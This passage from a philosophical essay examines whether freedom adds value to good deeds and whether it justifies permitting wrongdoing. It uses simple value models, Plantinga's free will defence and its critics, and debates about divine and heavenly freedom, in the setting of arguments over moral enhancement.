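In the other pair, one donor chooses to give to charity, while another donor's money goes there because of an accountant's error. If the amounts are the same, people receive the same help, yet the chosen gift seems better. This suggests that a good deed can have value beyond the benefit it produces.

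It is less clear that the extra value comes from freedom. The second donor didn't intend to give anything, showed no generosity, and can hardly be said to have made the transfer at all. A fairer comparison, and the one that matters for moral enhancement, is between two people who both want to help and decide to give, one made generous by upbringing and the other by a drug. It is far from obvious that the second of these gifts is worth less. A donor's choice also doesn't have to involve the freedom to do wrong. Most people think that giving to charity is often more than duty requires, so a donor who kept the money might have done nothing wrong.

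### When the free world wins

The catalyst view can also be put as a formula. If freedom multiplies the value of what people do by m, and m is greater than 1, the free world is better when

m(g − b) > g*

Danaher's argument doesn't depend on particular numbers, but an example can illustrate it. Suppose g* is 100 and m is 1.5. If free people do 90 units of good and 10 of harm, their world scores 1.5 × (90 − 10), or 120, which is better than the unfree world's 100. If they do 60 units of good and 40 of harm, their world scores 1.5 × (60 − 40), or 30, which is much worse.

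The next table compares the catalyst view with two others. On one, freedom is a fixed good that adds 50 whatever people do. On the other, freedom is weightless in bad deeds, so it multiplies the good by 1.5 but leaves the harm unchanged. With these numbers, a free world without wrongdoing is worth 150 on all three views, and the unfree world is worth 100.

| Good and harm in the free world | Fixed good | Weightless in bad deeds | Catalyst |
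|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good, no harm | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 90 good, 10 harm | 130 | 125 | 120 |
| 82 good, 18 harm | 114 | 105 | 96 |
| 60 good, 40 harm | 70 | 50 | 30 |

The table has no column for organic wholes because Moore's principle gives no rule for calculating the value of a whole. The catalyst view is a special case of that principle, in which freedom is worth nothing alone but a good deed is worth more when done freely.

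In the second row, the free world beats the unfree one on every view, despite its wrongdoing. In the third row, it wins on two views but narrowly loses on the catalyst view, on which each wrong in a free world counts for more than the harm it does. So if Danaher is right about freedom, nobody can prefer free worlds to unfree ones without considering how people behave in them, but Hauskeller could still be right about the ranking.

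An objection to enhancement also doesn't have to assume that freedom is an intrinsic good. Suppose a treatment turned the world in the second row into the unfree world. All the wrongdoing would stop and people would do more good than before, but the world's value would still fall from 120 to 100. To answer this objection, Danaher has to rely on the other half of his case, that enhancement need not take away freedom.

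The catalyst view sets a limit that the fixed-good view lacks. On the fixed-good view, a free world can be better than an unfree one even when free people do far more harm than good, if f is large enough. The catalyst view rules this out, because g − b is negative when harm exceeds good, and multiplying it by a larger number makes it more negative. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga attaches a similar condition to his claim about the value of free creatures. *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil* (Cohen, 2025) quotes him as supposing that they do more good than evil. At least where free beings do more harm than good, the catalyst view also conflicts with what Kenneth Himma calls the value thesis, that free beings make a world morally preferable, other things equal.

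A multiplier of 1.5 is probably much too high when lives are at stake. It would make ten free murders as bad as fifteen unfree killings, but few people would choose to prevent ten murders rather than fourteen killings by men with brain tumours. Similarly, it would make 100 meals given freely better than 140 that arrived through an accountant's error, and hungry people could reasonably disagree. These cases do not settle the matter, because a rescuer may be right to ignore something that has value, as the example of the slave traders showed. But they suggest that freedom matters far less to the value of a deed than its effects on other people do, at least when those effects are large.

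With a multiplier of 1.05, the free world is better than the unfree world, which has a value of 100, only if its good exceeds its harm by more than about 95 units. If good and harm together come to 100, as in the table, the free world must contain less than about 2.4 units of harm. On the catalyst view, some worlds with wrongdoing would still be better than a world without it, but very few.

### Blocking only the wicked acts

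Danaher further concludes that if freedom adds nothing good to a wicked act, an intervention that blocks only wicked acts loses nothing good. This would be convenient for defenders of moral enhancement, because they could prevent murders and still keep everything that makes freedom worth having.

With a multiplier of 1.5, the free world with 90 units of good and 10 of harm is worth 120. If a device stops the harmful acts without replacing them, and the good deeds stay free, the world's value rises to 135. But if the device makes every deed unfree, the good deeds lose their multiplier and the value falls to 90, which is worse than leaving the wrongdoers alone. So Danaher's conclusion holds only if the remaining good deeds stay free.

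There are also cases in between. Let u be the amount of good that people go on doing but no longer do freely. Blocking the wicked acts gains mb, because each unit of harm had counted m times over, and it loses (m − 1)u. It improves the world when

mb > (m − 1)u

In the example, the gain is 15 and the loss is half of u, so the device improves the world if fewer than 30 of the 90 units of good become unfree. Serious wrongs make this condition easier to meet because they increase b. A smaller multiplier also makes it easier to meet. With a multiplier of 1.05, the gain is 10.5 and the loss is at most 4.5, so the device would be worth having even if it made every good deed unfree.

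The deeds most likely to lose their freedom are those in which someone could have done something wicked and decided against it. If a man wants to hurt a child but holds back, it seems he does not do so freely if a device would have stopped him anyway, though philosophers disagree about whether a person can act freely when something would prevent the alternative. A man who spends the afternoon teaching his daughter to swim, with no thought of harming anyone, would lose much less freedom.

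Pereboom gives a reason to think that little would be lost even in the first man's case. He argues against Swinburne's view that it is valuable to choose freely between right and wrong while really tempted to do wrong. If someone has a strong desire to abuse children, Pereboom says in the chapter that Triablogue reproduces, we offer therapy to weaken or remove it. We don't hesitate on the grounds that therapy would deprive the person of free decisions to resist. Pereboom estimates that well over ninety per cent of people alive today have never committed a horrible wrong or seriously struggled with the desire to, and nobody thinks that their lives would have been more valuable with such a struggle, even if they had won it every time.

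The argument makes a persuasive case that the desire is bad for the person who has it and dangerous to others. But it does not quite show that resisting the desire has no value, since people admire a man who is tempted to do something terrible and never does it. Therapy of this kind, if it succeeds, removes the man's desire to hurt anyone, whereas a device that blocks acts would leave him wanting to hurt people but unable to, much like Alex at the demonstration.

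## The free will defence and whether free beings make a world better

Hauskeller's ranking puts a world of free people who always do right above all others. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, J. L. Mackie (1955) argued that believers have no good explanation for why an all-powerful and perfectly good God did not create that world. The best-known reply is Alvin Plantinga's *free will defence*, which holds that even an all-powerful God might have been unable to create it. God would then have had to choose among the lower-ranked worlds. The defence therefore also requires a free world with some wrongdoing to be better than a world without free beings. Critics of moral enhancement rely on much the same ranking.

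### Mackie's argument

Mackie starts from the beliefs that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists. These don't contradict one another by themselves, so he adds two principles. One is that anything good gets rid of as much evil as it can, and the other is that nothing is beyond the power of an omnipotent being. If both principles are true, a good and omnipotent God would have eliminated all evil. Mackie lets believers say that omnipotence does not include doing what is logically impossible, such as making a square circle.

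Believers can point out that some good things logically require something bad, as sympathy requires suffering and courage requires danger. If sympathy and courage are worth more than the pain involved, a good God might allow the pain. Mackie replies that this doesn't explain cruelty and cowardice, the corresponding evils. Believers usually attribute these to human freedom, which they consider even more valuable. On this view, it is better for people to act freely and sometimes go wrong than to be what Mackie calls "innocent automata".

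Mackie thinks God did not have to choose between making people free and making them good. If it is logically possible for someone to freely choose what is right on one occasion, it is logically possible on every occasion, so an omnipotent God could have made people who were free and always did right. If a believer insists that freedom requires some wrong choices, Mackie replies that free choices would then have to be random ones that don't come from the person's character, and it is hard to see why random choices would be so valuable.

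Mackie also asks why God does not leave people alone when they will choose well and step in when they begin to choose badly. He thinks that if God could do this but doesn't, a free wrong choice must be worth having despite its wrongness, which is the opposite of what believers say about sin. His conclusion doesn't follow, because a believer can value the power to choose without valuing the wrong choice.

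### Plantinga's reply

In *God, Freedom, and Evil*, Plantinga (1977) distinguishes a *theodicy*, which tries to give God's actual reason for permitting evil, from a *defence*, which only describes a reason God might have. Mackie claimed that the beliefs contradict one another, and a possible reason is enough to show that they don't.

Plantinga illustrates the method with a behaviourist who holds that thinking is nothing but movements of the larynx. The behaviourist claims it is contradictory to say that Jones did not move his larynx after 30 April but did some thinking in May. To refute him, we can imagine that surgeons removed Jones's larynx on 30 April and that Jones spent May writing a paper on Kant. If this could have happened, there is no contradiction, even if it never did happen.

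Plantinga then rejects Mackie's principle that a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can. A doctor could end the pain of a bruised knee by amputating the leg, but she isn't a bad person if she doesn't. A good being can permit an evil if removing it would cause a worse one or destroy a good that outweighs it. The question is whether freedom could be such a good.

Plantinga uses "freedom" to mean libertarian freedom, which requires that earlier events do not settle the choice. A person is *significantly free* if he has this freedom over an act that would be wrong for him to do and right to omit, or the reverse. For example, he can be significantly free in deciding whether to keep a promise, but not normally in choosing between two breakfast cereals.

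The defence holds that a world with significantly free creatures who freely do more good than evil is more valuable, all else being equal, than a world with no free creatures. God can create such creatures, but he can't cause them to do only what is right, because then they would not be doing it freely. Robert Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, separates two claims. One is that some evil would be worth permitting for the sake of creatures who freely do right when they could have done wrong. The other is that it is possible that God could not have had such creatures without any wrongdoing.

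Compatibilists reject the second claim. They think God could have given everyone a character that always led them to do right, and that people acting from such characters would be free. Some add that a person is free if he would have acted differently had he chosen to. Plantinga answers that one might as well say that jail does not limit a prisoner's freedom, since he could come and go as he pleased if he were not in jail. In an earlier book, he had suggested that anyone who disliked his use of "free" could substitute a word such as "unfettered". Lewis, himself a compatibilist, replies that the dispute is about value rather than words. Many compatibilists think that if people could act on their own good characters without anyone coming to harm, they would gain nothing from also having choices that nothing had settled in advance, and certainly nothing that would justify a massacre.

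### Why the best world might be out of reach

Even if freedom is libertarian, Mackie's main point still needs an answer. A world where free people always do right is logically possible, so an omnipotent God should be able to create it. Plantinga replies that whether such a world exists isn't entirely up to God.

Plantinga's example is Curley Smith, an imaginary mayor of Boston who takes a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition to a new road. Suppose that Curley would also have freely accepted $20,000. There is a possible world in which he is offered the smaller bribe and freely turns it down, but God can't bring that world about. If God arranges the offer and leaves Curley free, Curley takes the money, and if God makes him refuse, he doesn't refuse freely. So the worlds God can create depend partly on what Curley would freely do.

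There are possible worlds in which Curley is significantly free and never does wrong. But perhaps each of them contains at least one choice at which he would in fact go wrong if God set up everything else in that world and left the choice to him. Plantinga calls this condition *transworld depravity*. If Curley has it, God can't create a world in which Curley is significantly free and always does right. God could create other people instead, but perhaps everyone he could have created has the same condition. In that case, God could avoid moral evil only by creating nobody with significant freedom.

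Plantinga extends this to the amount of wrongdoing, arguing it is possible that God also could not have created any world with as much moral good as the actual one and less moral evil. He doesn't claim that any of this is true, since a defence doesn't require it.

The reasoning assumes that there are facts about what people would freely do in situations that never arise, including people who never exist. It is not obvious what could make these facts true. Lewis points out that it can't be the person's own choice, because he never makes it. It can't be God's decision either, because God could then have decided that everyone would freely do right. Someone who believes in these facts has to accept that nothing makes them true. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* accepts a standard theory of such facts and argues that the defence fails anyway. It argues that God must be able to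 create at least one of a pair of worlds, each with a significantly free creature who never chooses wrongly. If so, Plantinga has not described a real possibility.

In *A New Free Will Defense*, Pruss (2002) does not rely on these facts. Suppose that God's goodness made it impossible for him to create anyone who ever does wrong. If God exists necessarily and everyone else is his creature, then nobody else could do wrong. But Pruss holds that a created person who freely refrains from a wrong must have been able to commit it, so nobody God created could be significantly free. Pruss thinks the greatest conceivable being could create significantly free people, so he rejects the idea that God's goodness rules out creating wrongdoers. He argues only that God's nature does not forbid a world with wrongdoing, and does not try to show that God would be justified in creating one.

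Pruss still has to assume that significant freedom is valuable. His reason for thinking so is that a person earns merit when she freely refrains from doing wrong. He considers the objection that people who were unable to neglect their duty could still earn merit by doing more than it requires. He answers that a generous person who could have neglected her duty has a double merit, because she could have done less than her duty and instead did more. This is a reason to admire her, but it does not show how much suffering her extra merit is worth, particularly when someone else suffers.

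### Lewis on the price of freedom

Lewis was an atheist, but he said he wished the free will explanation at least some success. He thinks a defence is too easy to be interesting. To show this, he invents one in which despair, malice and torture are among the best things in life, and a loving God gives everyone some of the good things. The story is absurd, but a defence doesn't have to be plausible. If a false judgment about value can still be possibly true, as Lewis believes, the story succeeds as a defence. He would rather look for explanations that are at least somewhat plausible, even if nobody can be sure of them.

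Critics of moral enhancement also need more than a mere possibility. To justify withholding a drug that prevents murders, a government would need some reason to think that freedom actually is worth more than the victims' lives.

In one respect, though, God's choice is harder to justify than the government's. A dentist may cause pain because she has no other way to save the tooth, but an omnipotent God could save it painlessly, since he is not bound by laws of cause and effect. Lewis concludes that God can be excused for allowing an evil only if allowing it is *logically* connected to gaining the good. Freedom seems to meet this condition, because leaving people free to do wrong logically implies allowing them to do it.

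But it matters which kind of freedom is valuable. Lewis imagines a great painting that dirt has slowly covered and, by luck, turned into a different great painting. Cleaning it would restore the first but destroy the second. Whether to clean it is a momentous choice, but neither option is wrong. If such choices are significant enough, God could have left people free to choose among goods but unable to choose evil, just as he left them able to walk but not to fly. People can also think wicked thoughts, so God could have given them significant freedom in Plantinga's sense by controlling everything they did and leaving only their thoughts free. Anyone who thinks this is too little freedom should explain why.

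Lewis also doubts that God could have made a reasonable bet on freedom and lost. An ordinary gambler learns the result too late to change his mind, but according to Christian doctrine, God foresees what will come of the plan he actually carries out. If he were going to regret that plan, he would regret it from the start and choose another. He would have no regrets only if the result was at least as good as he could have expected from any alternative. In that case, a gamble on freedom could be expected to turn out about as badly as the actual world, or worse, which Lewis thinks makes it harder to believe that freedom was worth the risk.

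If God knew what everyone would freely do in every situation, as Plantinga supposes, he would not be gambling. But then he could apparently adopt a version of Mackie's suggestion and leave people free only when he knew they would do right. Lewis calls this *selective freedom*.

Transworld depravity implies that selective freedom would not work, which shows how strange the condition is. Suppose God gave Curley only one significantly free choice, over whether to steal an apple. If Curley were transworld depraved, he would steal it, because otherwise God could have created a world in which he was significantly free and never did wrong. He would also have done wrong if God had given him any other single choice instead. Lewis describes a man who would do wrong on the first day God left him free, whichever day that was, so withholding his freedom on Monday would only postpone the wrong to Tuesday.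 The same pattern might have to hold between people on islands with no contact, so that withholding freedom from a man on one island would mean that a man on another did wrong. Lewis finds this consistent but not plausible, "except as a last resort for heroic faith".

A believer can object that selective freedom would be bogus. If God would have withheld my freedom had I been going to do wrong, it seems I never had the chance to do wrong. Lewis replies that God might have resolved to leave me free whatever I did. If I had then done wrong, I would still have been free, and God would have been mistaken. Many believers think God cannot be mistaken, and Lewis admits he can't settle whether this defeats his reply. He thinks it depends on how God's foreknowledge works.

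Lewis quotes Augustine's view that a creature who sins by free will is better than one that is sinless only because it has no free will, just as a runaway horse is better than a stone that stays put only because it can't move. Lewis answers that an unfree man is a good deal better than a stone, and asks readers to think of "the victims beneath the horse's hooves". An unfree man could still feel pain and enjoy music, so he lacks far less than a stone does.

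### Himma's four worlds

Augustine's comparison doesn't isolate freedom, because horses and stones also differ in other ways. Kenneth Himma (2009) tries to isolate it in *The free-will defence*. He tests the value thesis, the thesis that the existence of free beings by itself makes a world better, other things equal. Plantinga's claim adds a condition about how those beings behave.

Himma asks whether common moral intuitions support the thesis that free beings make a world better. He begins with Worlds 1 and 2, which differ in suffering. The one with less suffering is clearly better, so people can compare whole worlds when the difference between them matters. Worlds 3 and 4 contain the same terrible suffering and differ only in whether the beings who cause it act freely. If the thesis is right, the world with free beings should seem better, but Himma finds no intuition that it is.

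This matters because the problem of evil gets much of its force from the intuition that a good God would not let people suffer terribly. Himma thinks an answer to the problem needs some intuitive support of its own. His test doesn't show that the value thesis is false, but if the thesis is only a philosopher's assumption, it is a poor reason to set aside a strong conviction about suffering.

Defenders of the value thesis can reply, as they could about Danaher's two murderers, that the free wrongdoers' guilt cancels the value of their freedom. The suffering may also be so terrible that nobody notices anything else. If two people are trapped in burning houses, we don't care which house has the better furniture, but it doesn't follow that furniture has no value.

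A second pair of worlds would avoid these problems. Neither contains serious suffering, and people in both treat each other with equal kindness, but in one they are kind freely and in the other they could not have been otherwise. Many people would probably say the free world is better, although Huxley, who was willing to be wound up like a clock, might not have cared. If they are right, freedom can improve a world. But it may do so only when people use it well, as several accounts of its value in the previous section allow, and in that case the value thesis would still be false of worlds like 3 and 4.

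Plantinga's proviso lets him accept that result. He claims only that free creatures who do more good than evil make a world better, so he need not prefer a world of free torturers to a world of unfree ones. Because of the proviso, anyone who uses his claim to explain actual wrongdoing has to show that free creatures do more good than evil, whereas a defence requires only that they *could*. In a companion paper of 2010, Himma considers this version of the argument and the good and evil that free beings actually do.

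Himma's claim about common intuition is partly a claim about psychology, for which philosophers' reactions to imaginary worlds are weak evidence. A survey could test it by describing the worlds to people and asking which is better, but it would also have to include the pair of kind worlds. Answers about Worlds 3 and 4 alone would not distinguish people who think freedom is worthless from people who think guilt cancels its value.

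### Love that nobody can command

Defenders of freedom often appeal to love. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the philosopher of religion John Hick compares a God who made people love him to a hypnotist who plants trust and devotion in a patient's mind. The patient might feel completely devoted, but the hypnotist would know where the devotion came from and could not value it as he would devotion freely given. If love is among the best things in life and has to be free, a world without freedom would lack something very important.

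Himma replies that people treasure love that nobody chose to give. A small child doesn't choose to love her mother, and a dog doesn't choose to be devoted to its owner. Neither has the kind of free will the defence is about. Yet parents don't think a toddler's affection is fake, or look forward to her being able to withhold it.

The hypnotist's patient still seems different from the toddler. One explanation is that the hypnotist planted the patient's devotion for his own benefit, whereas nobody planted the toddler's. The case would then show that it is bad to manufacture someone's love for oneself, which is true even if love doesn't have to be free. A defender of Hick might say instead that we expect more from adults, whose love involves judging another person and making a commitment. This is a better reply, since marriage vows would mean little from someone who could not have refused to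 make them. But the freedom that matters to adult love is the freedom to say no. Turning down a proposal is not wrong, so it is not clear why that freedom should have to include the freedom to murder.

Hick concedes to Mackie that God could have made people who always freely acted rightly towards one another, but he thinks God could not guarantee that they would freely love *him*. Hick's argument from love therefore gives no direct reason for allowing people to hurt each other.

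The philosopher John Bishop, whose view Lewis reports, makes love central in a different way. Even if God could prevent all wrongdoing by guiding people's choices through their characters, he would have to manage their lives in great detail. Bishop thinks this would destroy the value of "fully autonomous mutual loving relationships" between God and his creatures. Lewis suggests imagining one human being managing another in this way, and most people would be appalled to learn that a husband had secretly arranged every influence on his wife's character. The argument doesn't require libertarian freedom, so compatibilists can use it too. But Bishop worries that God could avoid spoiling the relationship only by giving up some of his power, and with it his omnipotence, which few believers would accept.

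### Responsibility for other people

Richard Swinburne gives what may be the best reason for giving people the power to do harm. He thinks it is good for people to have deep responsibility for one another, which they can have only if others' lives depend on what they do. If the worst I could do to you was withhold a luxury, very little about your life would depend on me. Swinburne compares God to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one. If the father watched every move and stepped in at the first mistake, the elder son could fairly complain that he had not really been given the job.

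This argument answers Himma more directly than the argument from love, because it describes a good that people recognise in ordinary life. If children always flourished whatever their parents did, many parents would feel that their lives had lost something important. It also helps to explain why the harm in a free world has to be real. As Lewis suggested with his example of a playpen for Stalin, freedom seems to matter less when nothing depends on how people use it. He also offers a religious reason for this, though he doesn't know whether it should appeal to Christians. The reason is that God sustains everything good in the world, and Stalin had a small share of the same power because the survival of so much that was good depended on his will.

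Lewis then imagines God's answer to a prisoner in the Gulag who prays for rescue. God refuses because a rescue would have taken the prisoner's fate out of Stalin's hands and made Stalin's choice between good and evil less significant. Lewis is unsure whether this answer is monstrous. It is at least an odd thing to say to the prisoner, who gets none of the benefit and may have been responsible for his children before Stalin's police took him away from them. If responsibility for others is so valuable, that is a reason to protect the people who would lose it as well as a reason to leave Stalin alone.

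Responsibility also comes in degrees. The father in Swinburne's example could let the elder son decide what his brother eats, what he learns and how late he stays up, and still stop him from drowning the boy. The elder son would lose one option but keep nearly all of his responsibility, so he would have little reason to complain.

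## Whether valuable freedom requires the ability to do wrong

Hauskeller's third world contains people who always do right and are not free to do wrong. So far, the comparison has treated them as having no moral freedom at all. But most Christians believe that God is free and cannot do wrong, and many believe the same of the saints in heaven. If such beings are possible, a world could rule out moral evil and still have free people in it.

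### Morriston's dilemma

Wes Morriston (2000) argues in *What is so good about moral freedom?* that God's goodness is a problem for the free will defence. Plantinga and Swinburne think the freedom to choose between good and evil is valuable enough to justify God in permitting wrongdoing. They also think God is good by nature, so he could never choose evil and therefore lacks this freedom. If this freedom is a great good, then God lacks a great good. If God is no worse without it, people might have been no worse without it either, and there would have been no victims of wrongdoing. Morriston concludes that Plantinga and Swinburne must give up either God's essential goodness or the free will defence.

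An atheist can ignore the dilemma in this form. But anyone who thinks that being unable to do wrong would not make a perfectly good being worse has to explain why it would make human beings worse.

In *Divine Freedom and the Problem of Evil*, Guleserian (2000) describes the creatures God could have made instead of us. A being has a *perfect will* if it always wills to do what it believes morality requires, which is different from moral conformity. Guleserian imagines a doctor who tries to murder his wife with an injection and accidentally cures her of a fatal disease neither of them knew she had. If all his crimes turned out this way, his conduct would be perfect but his will would still be wicked.

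Someone could have a perfect will *freely*, by always choosing rightly although she could have chosen wrongly, or *essentially*, meaning that she could not exist without it. Traditional believers say that God has a perfect will essentially and that this is better than having it freely. Guleserian infers that having it essentially would also be better for any creature that could. A creature could do so without knowing everything or being able to do everything, as long as its beliefs about right and wrong determined what it willed, as God's do on the traditional view. God could then ensure that no creature ever did wrong by telling each one enough about the situations it would face. Transworld depravity would not prevent this, because it concerns what creatures with moral freedom would do, and these creatures would lack moral freedom.

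One reply is that only God could be essentially good. A speaker in *Wes Morriston*, a Reasonable Faith podcast episode, says that if we were, we would be God. Guleserian considers a similar objection and answers it with an example from arithmetic. Even if God created the numbers and might not have done so, 5 would still have to be less than 7 as long as both existed. So a thing can have a property essentially even if it owes its existence to God. Guleserian admits he can't prove that creatures with essentially perfect wills are possible. If they are not, he thinks God could at least have made creatures whose moral beliefs *caused* them to will what was right, just as it may be part of a proton's nature to attract electrons.

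Guleserian concludes that the traditional view of God is mistaken, not that God should have made these creatures. He thinks it is more excellent to be able to do wrong and freely never do it. Similarly, Howard-Snyder (2017) argues in *Divine Freedom* that moral freedom is a great good, so God must have it and can therefore do wrong. This position is consistent, and it lets believers value the freedom to fall as highly as Harris does. But it means that nothing in God's nature guarantees he will never do something terrible, which few believers would be happy to accept.

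### Is God a special case?

Franks (2015), in *Divine Freedom and Free Will Defenses*, replies to Guleserian that God has no duty to create the best creatures he can. Franks relies on Robert Adams's argument that God wrongs nobody by creating a less excellent world, so long as the people in it have lives worth living, could not have been happier in any other world, and would not have existed in the better one. There may also be no best world, just as there is no largest prime number, and then God could only choose a world that was good enough.

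Guleserian had already rejected this kind of excuse. He compares a universe of 100 trillion people, each of whom commits a crime such as rape or enslavement and does just enough good to outweigh it, with a universe of 100,000 people who each do many excellent things and tell one small lie. The larger universe could easily have the higher total of good minus evil, but he thinks it would be wrong to create it when the smaller one was available. Even if Adams's argument excuses God, its conclusion is only that God may create the worse of two worlds, so it cannot support the claim that a free world with wrongdoing is better than a world without any.

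Franks also replies that a perfect will would not really be the creature's own. The explanation for why God does good lies entirely in God, but Guleserian's creatures do good because God gave them a nature, beliefs and powers that guaranteed they would. Franks concludes that the moral value of what they do traces back to God.

This gives a reason to treat God and creatures differently, but the reason is about where a good will comes from and doesn't show that the ability to do wrong is valuable. If a creature could be the source of its own choices and still be unable to do wrong, Franks's objection would not apply to it.

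Morriston doubts that God differs from us even in this respect. God did not choose his nature, so Morriston thinks God is subject to it in the same way that we are subject to ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes his later example of Bonnie Chance, a woman who comes into existence by pure chance with a nature that allows her to choose only what reason and morality require. Nobody made her that way, but Morriston thinks she is plainly not free, because her nature, not Bonnie herself, is responsible for her good behaviour.

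Some philosophers answer that God is identical with his nature, so it cannot constrain him. Others say that God causes his own nature, which looks circular, since he would already need a nature to cause anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most recent writers on the subject do not think that God always needs alternatives to act freely. They may be right, but they are conceding that at least one kind of freedom does not include the ability to do wrong.

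### Timpe and Mawson on what people need

In *The Best Thing in Life is Free*, Timpe says that perfect freedom includes being unable to do wrong. On his view, an agent can fail to act on the best reasons because it overlooks a reason, weighs its reasons badly, or is too weak-willed to do what it thinks best. God has none of these faults, and nothing outside God stops him from doing wrong. So his inability to do wrong restricts him no more than an inability to make arithmetic mistakes would.

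Timpe thinks human beings still need to be able to do wrong at some point in their lives, because otherwise they could not form their own characters. He draws an analogy with a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive any better but is responsible for his driving because he chose to get drunk. Similarly, a woman who can no longer bring herself to lie deserves credit for her honesty if she became honest through her own free choices.

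Timpe discusses three groups of people who cannot choose evil. Morriston invented the *alphas*, whom God or a fortunate upbringing made good, and the *betas*, who came into existence good for no reason. Morriston thought it would be absurd to praise the betas and not the alphas. Timpe agrees, but he would praise neither group, because none of them had any part in becoming good. He adds the *gammas*, who were once able to do wrong and whose own choices gave them a character that now makes it impossible. The gammas may now be exactly like the alphas, but Timpe thinks only the gammas are responsible for the good they do.

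It is not clear how God can be responsible on this account, since he never formed his character either. Timpe says that God differs from the betas because he doesn't just happen to be good. But if the betas deserve no praise because they had no part in becoming good, it is hard to see how they would deserve it if their goodness had been necessary.

Timpe also concedes that he sees no reason to value the ability to sin for its own sake. People need it to develop a good character and no longer need it once they have one. On this view, if people could develop a good character in some other way, they would lose nothing by never having been able to sin.

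In *Freedom, human and divine*, T. J. Mawson (2005) thinks the ability to do wrong is good for human beings but would be bad for God. He calls an ability a *power* if it is good to have and a *liability* if it is not. Being able to ruin dinner by accident, for example, is a liability. The same ability can be either, depending on the circumstances. Mawson retells Seneca's story of a captured Spartan boy who killed himself rather than be a slave. Being able to kill himself gave the boy some power over his life, but only because he could not escape.

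Mawson thinks something similar is true of the ability to do wrong. People have limited means and knowledge, so they sometimes reasonably believe that they can't get what they want without doing wrong. In that situation, he says, the ability to do wrong is a power. God can get anything he wants by good means, and knows it, so the same ability would be useless to him.

Mawson supports this with a story in which a friend on holiday has asked you to open her letters. Two universities have offered her jobs, and so has the government agency that inspects universities. Mawson supposes that the agency is so evil that it would be wrong for anyone to work there. You know that your friend would do more good and be happier at either university. If you don't tell her about the agency's offer, she will accept one of the others and never find out about it. Mawson says most people feel there is at least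 some reason to tell her. He takes this to show that it is good for her to be able to make the wrong choice.

But if the agency had turned her down, she would have had the same two offers and been just as unable to take the third job, and it is hard to see what of value she would have lost. The trouble in Mawson's story may be that a friend deceived her and made the decision for her.

Mawson grants that if people knew for certain that they would enjoy everlasting fulfilment with God, the ability to do wrong would be a liability for them too. If so, its value to them depends on their lacking that certainty.

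### The saints in heaven

Christians have a further reason to think about people who are free and cannot do wrong, because on the traditional view the redeemed in heaven have free will and can no longer sin. But if something constrains their wills, it seems odd to call them free. Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, call this the Problem of Heavenly Freedom, a name they take from James Sennett.

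Pawl and Timpe (2013), in *Heavenly Freedom*, treat the redeemed much like Timpe's gammas. They say that the redeemed are held back by a constraint within themselves, which does not make them unfree because they formed it freely. Compatibilists can answer more simply that the redeemed are free because they act on their own good characters. Pawl and Timpe reject compatibilism here, partly because they think it would make God the author of sin. Cowan (2011), in *Compatibilism and the Sinlessness of the Redeemed in Heaven*, defends the compatibilist view against them.

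Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, denies that past choices can make present ones free and proposes instead that the redeemed can sin. Kittle, in *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, also denies that past choices can do this, but thinks Matheson is wrong to say that a free choice has value only if the person keeps the ability to choose.

Heaven is an example of freedom without the ability to do wrong if Pawl and Timpe are right, but not if Matheson is. On Pawl and Timpe's view, the best life a human being can have does not include that ability, and people would need it only before they reach heaven. Even then, it isn't obvious that they would need to be able to do anything very bad. A child can learn to be honest by having the chance to lie about who broke a vase, without also having the chance to commit perjury at a murder trial. Many Christians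 also believe that babies who die go to heaven. If they do and can't sin there, they never formed their characters by choosing between right and wrong.

### Choosing among good things

God might be unable to choose evil and still have many choices, such as which of several equally good worlds to create. Yishai Cohen, in his 2025 article on God's opposition to evil, suggests that God could have given people a similar kind of freedom. Cohen calls an act *morally innocent* if the person could have done something else, but none of the alternatives was forbidden or required.

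His example is a man with a spare ticket to a rugby match. If the man's only options are to give it to a friend or selfishly let it go to waste, and wasting it would be wrong, he is significantly free in Plantinga's sense. If his only options are to give it to one friend or to another, and either would be fine, his choice is morally innocent. He still decides for himself, and nothing has to determine his choice in advance, so this kind of freedom can be fully libertarian.

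*Let's Play GOLF!* (Cowan, 2021) describes what people might be like if God had given them free choice only among good alternatives, as the philosopher Peter Geach suggested he could have. Cowan doesn't think God could do this by making people who never thought of doing evil, because anyone who knows what is right must also have some idea of what is wrong. He instead imagines people who understand what cruelty is but find the thought of it so repugnant that they never want to be cruel. They choose freely among good options, some of which can be better than others. One of them might spend a free afternoon visiting a lonely neighbour or practising the violin, and neither choice would be wrong.

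Cohen's main argument is that a world of innocent people could be just as valuable as a world of significantly free ones. Suppose that a significantly free act of doing one's duty is worth twice as much as a similar innocent act. God could then make up the difference by creating twice as many people with innocent freedom. In general, if a dutiful free act is worth s and an innocent one is worth i, then M innocent acts are at least as valuable as N dutiful ones when

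M × i ≥ N × s

Even if s is a thousand times i, M only has to be a thousand times N, and an omnipotent God could create that many people. Since nobody in the innocent world does wrong, the extra people do not have to make up for any harm. Transworld depravity again makes no difference, because these people have no wrong options to take.

The argument also avoids Plantinga's reply to Mackie that removing an evil can destroy a good that outweighs it. Cohen answers that God could replace that good with another. If the new good is worth at least as much, removing the evil does not make the world worse.

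God could keep the number of people the same and give each of them twice as many innocent choices, perhaps by letting them live longer. This would avoid the objection that having more people doesn't make up for their having a less valuable kind of freedom, an objection that might seem especially strong if nobody has to maximise the number of agents. Guleserian's two universes also suggest that a higher total is not always better, but Guleserian cared about the moral character of each person, and the innocent would do well by that standard.

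### Lexical priority

Cohen says the only way to block this argument is to give significantly free acts *lexical priority* over innocent ones. This means that no number of innocent acts, not even an infinite number, could outweigh one significantly free act. If significantly free acts were only much more valuable, enough innocent acts could still make up for losing one.

Cohen doubts that free acts are more valuable when the person could have done wrong. Their value seems to come from the person's being able to do otherwise and being the author of what he does, and both can be true of someone who could not have done wrong. Augustine, Anselm and Leibniz even thought that God, who cannot do wrong, has greater freedom than we do.

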